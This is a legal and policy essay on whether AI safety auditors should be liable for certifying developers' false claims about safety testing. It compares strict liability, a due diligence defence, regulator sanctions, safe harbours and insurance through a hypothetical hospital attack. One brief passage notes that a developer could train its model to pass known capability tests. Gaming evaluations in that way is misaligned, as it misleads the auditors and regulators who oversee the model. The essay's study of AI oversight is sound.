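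Publishing the level would help readers judge how far to rely on an auditor's approval. It could also help a court, which should not judge an auditor that agreed to a brief inspection as though it had promised continuous surveillance. Illinois has no such scale, so two audits of very different depth could end with the same signed certification.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body much like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. California's registry is a modest step toward this. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor, but the law does not require it to inspect audits routinely.

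### Who could make an AI auditor pay?

Suppose an auditor certifies that a developer ran every test its framework required, but the auditor never opened the test records and the developer had skipped one test. The state fines the developer, its share price falls, and the model later contributes to an attack that injures people.

The developer has the most direct claim because it has a contract with the auditor. But that contract may cap damages, and the developer knew, or should have known, that it had skipped the test.

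Investors suing the auditor would face the rules described earlier for financial auditors. The Illinois audit report appears on a website, so Section 11 would not apply to the auditor unless a registration statement used the report and the auditor consented to being named as an expert. A fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 could rest on the auditor's own certification, much as the claim against BDO did. The developer's summary of the audit is a weaker basis, because under *Janus* the developer, not the auditor, makes that statement.

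An injured person would have to show that the audit was a service the auditor should have recognised as necessary for other people's safety. The auditor would answer that it checked compliance with a document, not the safety of a model. That answer is not very convincing if the document required the test that would have revealed the danger, but American courts have no settled rule for AI audits.

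Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties, though not by using the Illinois act.

| Claimant | Possible claim against the auditor | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hired the auditor | Breach of contract or negligence | A contractual limit on damages; the developer's own part in the failure |
| Investor in the developer | Fraud under Rule 10b-5; negligent misrepresentation; Section 11 if the auditor consented to the use of its report in a registration statement | Scienter and reliance for fraud; a limited duty of care for negligence; tracing the shares to the offering for Section 11 |
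| Person injured by a model | Negligence | Showing that the auditor owed a duty to protect them and that a careful audit would have prevented the injury |
| Regulator | FTC action if the auditor deceived the public about its work; SEC action for securities fraud or for aiding it; removal from California's registry from 2029 | No penalty for auditors in the Illinois act; no fine in California's registration law; proof of a misleading statement or the required state of mind |

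## Should AI safety auditors be liable for developers' false claims?

Under current law, an auditor that certifies a developer's claims without opening the test records has a good chance of owing no damages. Legislators could change this by giving investors or injured people a clearer right to sue. Whether they should depends largely on what the auditor certifies, because checking that a developer ran a test is a very different job from judging that its model is safe.

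### The case for liability

Kraakman argued for gatekeeper liability where penalties deter wrongdoers too little and gatekeepers have weak private incentives to stop them. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI.

Developers usually pick and pay their own auditors. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticises this arrangement in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay on recent plans for licensed private verifiers. One plan, the FRONTIER Act, is a bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026 and would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

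There are few large developers, so each is a valuable client. An audit firm whose only clients are four developers paying similar fees loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. Judge Easterbrook's argument about reputation assumed that no single client was valuable enough for an auditor to lie for it.

New audit firms also have little reputation to lose. Established firms have a reputation to protect, but Langenbucher points out that they may be selling consulting to the companies they audit. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test models, and may still own shares in their old employers. These groups also depend on developers' goodwill for access. Illinois will give auditors a right to the materials they need, but auditors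 will still want developers to hire them again.

Developers are hard to deter when the possible harm exceeds what they can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. Either accident would ruin the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. An auditor could guard against this by refusing to approve the riskier one.

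An auditor has far less money than the developer. If a catastrophe used up Anthropic's $131 billion, an audit firm's assets would add almost nothing to the victims' compensation. The case for auditor liability therefore has to rest on making auditors careful, not on compensating victims. The threat of losing more than it could gain by being lenient is enough to make an auditor careful. A firm that earns $5 million from a client and could lose $50 million has a strong reason to read the test records, even if the harm would run to billions.

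### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Langenbucher acknowledges that liability to outsiders has advantages in financial markets, because outsiders may be more willing to sue a lenient gatekeeper than the client that benefited from the leniency would be. But she argues that the usual objections are stronger for AI. Much of her evidence concerns hiring and credit-scoring software, so not all of it applies equally well to frontier audits.

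Her main objection is that the standards are unsettled. Accountants broadly agree on what makes a company a "going concern", but AI researchers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. Legislators who try to anticipate the risks of a fast-moving technology also tend to write vague rules. New York City, for example, requires audits of some hiring software for bias, but the measure it prescribes detects only some forms of discrimination. If nobody can predict what a court will treat as a failure, lawsuits and insurance become expensive, and cautious auditors demand precautions that aren't worth their cost.

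Unsettled standards are a good reason not to make an auditor guarantee that a model is "fair" or that a catastrophe is "unlikely", but a poor reason to excuse an auditor that wrongly certifies that a test took place in June. They are also a problem for negligence, because a court must decide what a careful auditor would have done. Under strict liability, the court need only decide whether the certified statement was false.

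Langenbucher also objects that auditors often have too little access to the models they audit. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and observe its answers. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine the training data and the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run the model in a controlled setting. She cites researchers who consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

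An auditor can't prevent false claims it has no way to detect, but the law can require developers to give auditors better access, and liability gives auditors a reason to insist on it. An auditor that can't see the test records can refuse to sign or certify only what it saw, so one that signs anyway has chosen to take the risk.

Economists generally want liability to fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Langenbucher argues that an auditor with limited access is not that party. For a similar reason, Trout (2024) would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for disasters. LawAI's comments on a state report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), also describe AI companies as often best placed to find cost-effective safeguards.

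Holding only the developer liable is probably right for injuries a model causes, since only the developer can redesign the model. But when a developer falsely claims to have run a safety test, it already knows that it skipped the test, and the cheapest way for anyone else to find out may be for an auditor to read the log. Exclusive developer liability would also protect the auditor from liability when the developer can't pay, which is when a gatekeeper is most needed under Kraakman's theory.

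Langenbucher's remaining objection is that the public will read too much into a certificate. Consumers may take it as approval of the whole product when the auditor checked only for bias, or only the paperwork. It would be unfair to make auditors pay for whatever readers assumed. A legislator can avoid this by limiting liability to the words the auditor signed, and by requiring auditors to state what they did not check, as California will from 2029.

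Her argument is convincing against making auditors strictly liable for how a model turns out, but much weaker against making them pay for carelessly certifying a false fact. She does not argue that careless auditors should be immune.

### Transparency and governance instead

Langenbucher would rely mainly on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards in general terms, and each audited company would receive a certificate or score. The public would learn what the auditor had tested without seeing the company's secrets. Developers could prepare for the tests, and regulators and rival auditors could improve them.

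She accepts that this has drawbacks. An auditor that has invented a better test would have to share it with competitors, and publishing methods early could make a poor one the standard. There may be another drawback when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that knows exactly how an auditor tests could train its model to pass. A single score may also lead readers to assume even more than they already do, because "passed" is easy to remember and few people will look up the methods behind it.

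Langenbucher's governance rules draw on the European system of notified bodies. The state would accredit gatekeepers and require them to be independent and competent. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body may not offer consultancy that could compromise its independence, and its staff may not help to design or sell the high-risk systems they assess. Europe relies on these rules and makes little use of lawsuits against certifiers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software but does not treat a certifier as the manufacturer. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in October 2025, would not have covered gatekeepers either. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this is more likely meant to protect the companies they certify than injured people.

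Accreditation is not enough, as the breast implant scandal shows. TÜV Rheinland was already a notified body when its auditors failed to notice the missing gel purchases at PIP. Accreditation can show that a firm is able to do a good audit, but not that it did one. Most developers that hire a notified body can still choose which one, so accreditation also leaves in place the incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed.

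Langenbucher also wants AI auditors to have something similar to the audit committee that financial auditors report to, which ideally consists of independent directors. The AI version would include people who can translate between engineers, lawyers and managers. In one survey she cites, 40 per cent of companies had a board committee responsible for overseeing AI in 2025, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. An auditor that found a skipped test could bypass the managers who had skipped it and report to the committee. The directors could still decide to do nothing, so the auditor would also need a way to report to the regulator.

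### Does liability discourage people from looking?

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers, but he warns that a developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that victims can use against it. The evidence may show that the model caused an injury, or that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A self-interested developer may therefore prefer not to test its model, or not to publish the results.

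Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Victims would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and evidence of fault would still matter for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone run it privately. If a criminal then used the model in a cyberattack, the victims might never be able to prove which model was involved. If the developer kept the model on its own servers instead, its logs could provide that proof. Strict liability therefore makes the riskier release more attractive to developers, because harm from it is harder to trace.

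He finds this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own technology. The new state laws help somewhat, since states can now fine a large developer that hides its test results. But they let each developer decide in its framework which tests to run.

The argument applies less directly to auditors. A developer that finds a danger has to fix it, disclose it or hide it, and all three can be expensive. An auditor that finds a false claim can protect itself by refusing to certify the claim or by describing the skipped test in its report, because it then hasn't made a false statement that anyone could sue over. Liability for false certificates therefore gives an auditor a reason to look for false claims, provided it can safely report what it finds.

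That reason no longer applies once the auditor has signed. If the auditor discovers in 2030 that its 2029 report was wrong, disclosing the mistake gives claimants evidence against it, just as a bad test result gives them evidence against a developer. The auditor may therefore prefer not to reopen old files. A legislature could reduce damages for auditors that promptly correct their own reports and penalise those that knowingly leave them uncorrected.

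As the PIP cases suggested, an auditor may also skip optional checks to avoid finding warning signs. A list of compulsory checks prevents this only for those it includes.

Auditor liability could also make developers more secretive. The auditor's working papers may become evidence in a lawsuit against the developer, so the developer has a reason to write less down and show the auditor as little as it can. Easterbrook worried about the same thing when he argued against a broad duty for accountants to expose their clients. A legal right of access helps only if the records exist, so the law must also require developers to keep them.

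Ramakrishnan's point about insolvency also applies to auditors, because most audit firms could not pay for a catastrophe. He argues that a negligence rule gives such a defendant a better incentive than strict liability, because taking care can save it from ruin. In the earlier example of an auditor with 100 clients, five of which hid a defect, extra tests cost $1.5 million per client and raised the detection rate from 60 to 80 per cent. Suppose the auditor can lose at most $100 million for each defect it misses. Under strict liability, the tests cut its expected damages from $2 million to $1 million per client, so it skips them. With a due diligence defence, the tests save it the full $2 million, because a careful auditor owes nothing for the defects it still misses, so it runs them as long as it knows that a court would expect them.

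Ramakrishnan also suggests using auditors to counteract the developer's incentive not to look. A court could make a developer pay extra damages if it injured someone and had not employed competent, credibly independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable. This would increase demand for auditors, but not necessarily for strict ones, since a developer might hire the most accommodating firm that a court would accept as independent. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can solve the problem, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

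### Protecting auditors who criticise

A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports what companies, researchers and campaigners thought about safe harbours for AI. The agency also asked whether an auditor that does a poor audit should answer to the public as well as to its client, but left the question open.

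The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, told the agency that auditors should not be absolutely liable, because it would be wrong to assume that they could detect novel risks. It preferred to divide liability among developers, auditors and the companies that use AI systems. It also warned of "liability-washing", in which a company orders an audit mainly to escape liability. Senator Dick Durbin opposed exempting those who develop, deploy or use AI systems from liability for the harm they cause.

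Mozilla's researchers wanted a narrower measure, a safe harbour protecting external auditors from retaliation for publishing unfavourable results. Another group proposed protecting good-faith audits from "undue liability risk or retaliation". Such protection matters most for researchers whom the developer has not hired. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, quote one such auditor who considered the law the biggest barrier to the work, because automatically collecting data from a website can violate its terms of service and possibly a federal computer-crime statute.

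These commenters had different lawsuits in mind. A developer might sue an evaluator for breaking its terms of service or publishing criticism, whereas someone who relied on an auditor's approval might sue because that approval was false. A safe harbour from the first kind of suit encourages candour, but extending it to the second rewards carelessness. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act already makes roughly this distinction by protecting accountants' reports to the SEC but not their earlier audit opinions.

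If legislators protect criticism but not approval, auditors may become too pessimistic, as credit rating agencies seem to have done after Dodd-Frank. An auditor could attach a vague warning to every report and escape liability without checking anything. The protection should therefore cover only specific findings that the auditor made in good faith and can support with evidence.

### Protecting developers who agree to oversight

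*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect the developer instead. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that later sponsored SB 813. He proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee AI companies. A developer could choose to join one. If that body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, nobody could sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models.

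Ball wanted competing bodies because he thought a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and nobody yet knows which approach works best. He would regulate the whole company, including its research practices and security, since individual models change almost every week. Regulating at the company level suits safety claims quite well, because whether a company followed its own framework is a question about the company, even if each missed test concerns a particular model.

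The proposal gives developers a strong reason to accept more oversight than the law requires. But Ball expected the private bodies to compete on cost as well as standards, and a developer seeking legal protection may prefer a cheap, undemanding one. He included safeguards against a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the bodies. LawAI still objects to certifiers that developers select and pay.

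The shield also makes the certifier's mistakes more harmful to everyone else. Suppose a criminal uses a carelessly certified model to attack a hospital. Without the shield, injured patients could at least try to sue a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. With it, they could not, and the certifier might not owe them a duty of care either. The case for holding certifiers liable for carelessness therefore grows with the protection their certificates give developers.

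### Insurers as checkers

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An auditor that approves a dangerous developer still collects its fee, but an insurer that misjudges one may have to pay the victims with its own money.

An insurer may even care more about safety than the company it insures. LawAI gives the example of a street where each homeowner spends too little on fire protection because part of the benefit goes to the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street saves money when fires don't spread, so it has a reason to demand better protection. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that helps them all.

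Other proposals spread the cost differently:

- Under Trout's scheme, the government would run the insurance. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk. If the fee depended mainly on computing power, as Trout recommends, a developer that skipped its tests might pay the same as one that ran them.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. Rivals would then have a reason to monitor each other, and might insure themselves jointly, as many of the largest American law firms do. They know the technology better than any insurer, but Ball warns that companies sharing safety information directly may breach antitrust law.
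- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would use their money to pay for it. This guarantees that some cash exists, but investors might simply demand a higher return instead of checking the developer's tests.

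Insurers may not want to cover auditors for this liability. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Mosaic, another insurer, considered the technology too much of a "black box". These requests concern everyday commercial uses of AI. A rare catastrophe would be even harder to price because insurers have no past claims to learn from.

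Insurers might also be poor checkers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to charge for the risk but did little to reduce it and never built a way to verify customers' security.

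An insurer also cares about a false statement only to the extent that it affects expected payouts. If a developer exaggerates its safety record but is unlikely to face a large claim, the insurer may charge a little more and say nothing to the public. It also has no financial reason to worry about losses above the policy limit. Insurance is therefore better suited to compensating victims than to policing false statements, unless the insurer has to publish what it finds.

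### One case under five rules

Suppose a developer announces in January 2031 that it has followed its framework for three years, and that its main model is unlikely to cause mass harm. An auditor signs both claims. It later emerges that in 2029 the developer skipped a required test of whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The test would have exposed a weakness that the developer could have fixed. Attackers use the model to disable a group of hospitals, and 200 people are seriously injured.

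Their losses come to $1 billion. The developer goes bankrupt and can pay $600 million, leaving $400 million uncovered. The auditor charged $5 million, spent $3 million on the work, and has $60 million in assets and insurance. It could have noticed the missing test by spending a day checking the log, but it accepted a manager's assurance.

Each rule in the table is assumed to be a new law that applies on its own. Under the first three rules, the injured people can sue the auditor.

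| Rule | Who pays the missing $400 million | What the auditor would check | Would it take the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, capped at ten times the fee | Auditor pays $50 million; victims lose $350 million | Test records and, as far as it can, the model's safety | Yes for the factual claim; probably not for the prediction |
| Due diligence defence, no cap | Auditor owes $400 million but can pay $60 million; victims lose $340 million | Everything a court is likely to expect, with careful records | Yes, once standards are clear |
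| Look-back certificate on past facts; careless auditor pays up to $50 million | Auditor pays $50 million; victims lose $350 million | Whether each required test took place in the last three years | Yes |
| Regulator-only sanctions: $1 million fine and two-year suspension | Nobody; victims lose $400 million | Whatever the regulator inspects | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance of $300 million for the developer | Insurer pays $300 million; victims lose $100 million | Whatever the insurer thinks will predict claims | Yes, if an insurer will cover the developer |

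Under **capped strict liability**, the auditor pays if it certified a false claim, however careful it was. It earned $2 million from the job, so it would accept this risk if it thought the chance of paying the full $50 million was below 4 per cent. For the factual claim, it can probably keep the chance that low by reading the logs.

The prediction is harder to judge, because unlikely events sometimes happen and so the attack doesn't prove it false. If the law makes the auditor pay after any mass harm, the auditor becomes an insurer of the model, and nobody can say whether the risk is nearer 0.1 or 10 per cent. A careful firm would refuse to sign the prediction, but one with almost no assets might still agree, so this rule also needs to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

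**The due diligence defence.** The auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably, and accepting a manager's word fails that test, as it did in BarChris. If the developer had forged a convincing log, a careful auditor might have owed nothing, leaving the victims to bear the full $400 million.

The prediction may count as an opinion, as PwC's audit report did, but the auditor still has a weak defence because the prediction depended partly on a test that was never run. Before signing another prediction, the auditor would want to know which tests a court would consider adequate. Until someone sets those standards, it might charge a great deal or refuse to sign. It would also keep detailed records of its work, some of which might help its defence more than they improve safety.

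In a **look-back certificate**, the auditor signs only the claim about the past three years and takes no position on the prediction. It compares the tests the framework required with dated records of the tests that were run. The test skipped in 2029 makes the certificate false, even if an earlier auditor also missed the gap. If this auditor had found and disclosed the gap, its certificate would have been true and it would have owed nothing.

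The injured people would have to prove that a careful check would have led the developer to run the test and fix the weakness. The auditor also needs a log it can trust. Municipal-bond underwriters can consult a public archive, but an AI auditor would rely on the developer's own records, and the developer could add a missing entry afterwards. The law could make this harder by requiring developers to file a dated record of each test with the state, without publishing the results.

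A fixed period can also end too soon. An audit in January 2033 would cover 2030 to 2032 and miss the failure in 2029, although the untested model might still be in use. It would be safer to make developers keep disclosing a skipped test until they run it or withdraw the model. The certificate also covers only whether the developer followed its framework, so a company with weak rules would pass if it followed them.

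**Sanctions by a regulator.** The victims receive nothing from the auditor, but the state can act before anyone is hurt. If an inspector had reviewed the audit soon after the auditor signed it and noticed the skipped test, the state could have suspended the auditor and alerted the developer before the attack. The state can act early only if it inspects audits routinely. Otherwise it will learn about the bad ones after an accident, as a court would.

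The suspension would cost the auditor more than the fine. An auditor with four clients, each worth $2 million a year in profit, would lose $16 million over two years. But if only a handful of firms can audit frontier developers, suspending one could leave its clients unable to get the audit they need. Regulators may therefore hesitate to suspend an auditor, just as prosecutors now have good reason not to destroy one of the four largest accounting firms.

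Under mandatory insurance, victims would recover more than under any other rule, because the law would require someone to set the money aside. The law would also have to stop the insurer from refusing to pay victims because the developer had lied about its tests.

The insurer would probably hire the auditor, so the auditor would no longer depend on the developer for its fee. If the auditor failed to open the log, the insurer could sue for breach of contract without having to establish that the auditor owed a duty of care to strangers. They could also agree beforehand which tests the auditor had to check and how much it would owe for missing one.
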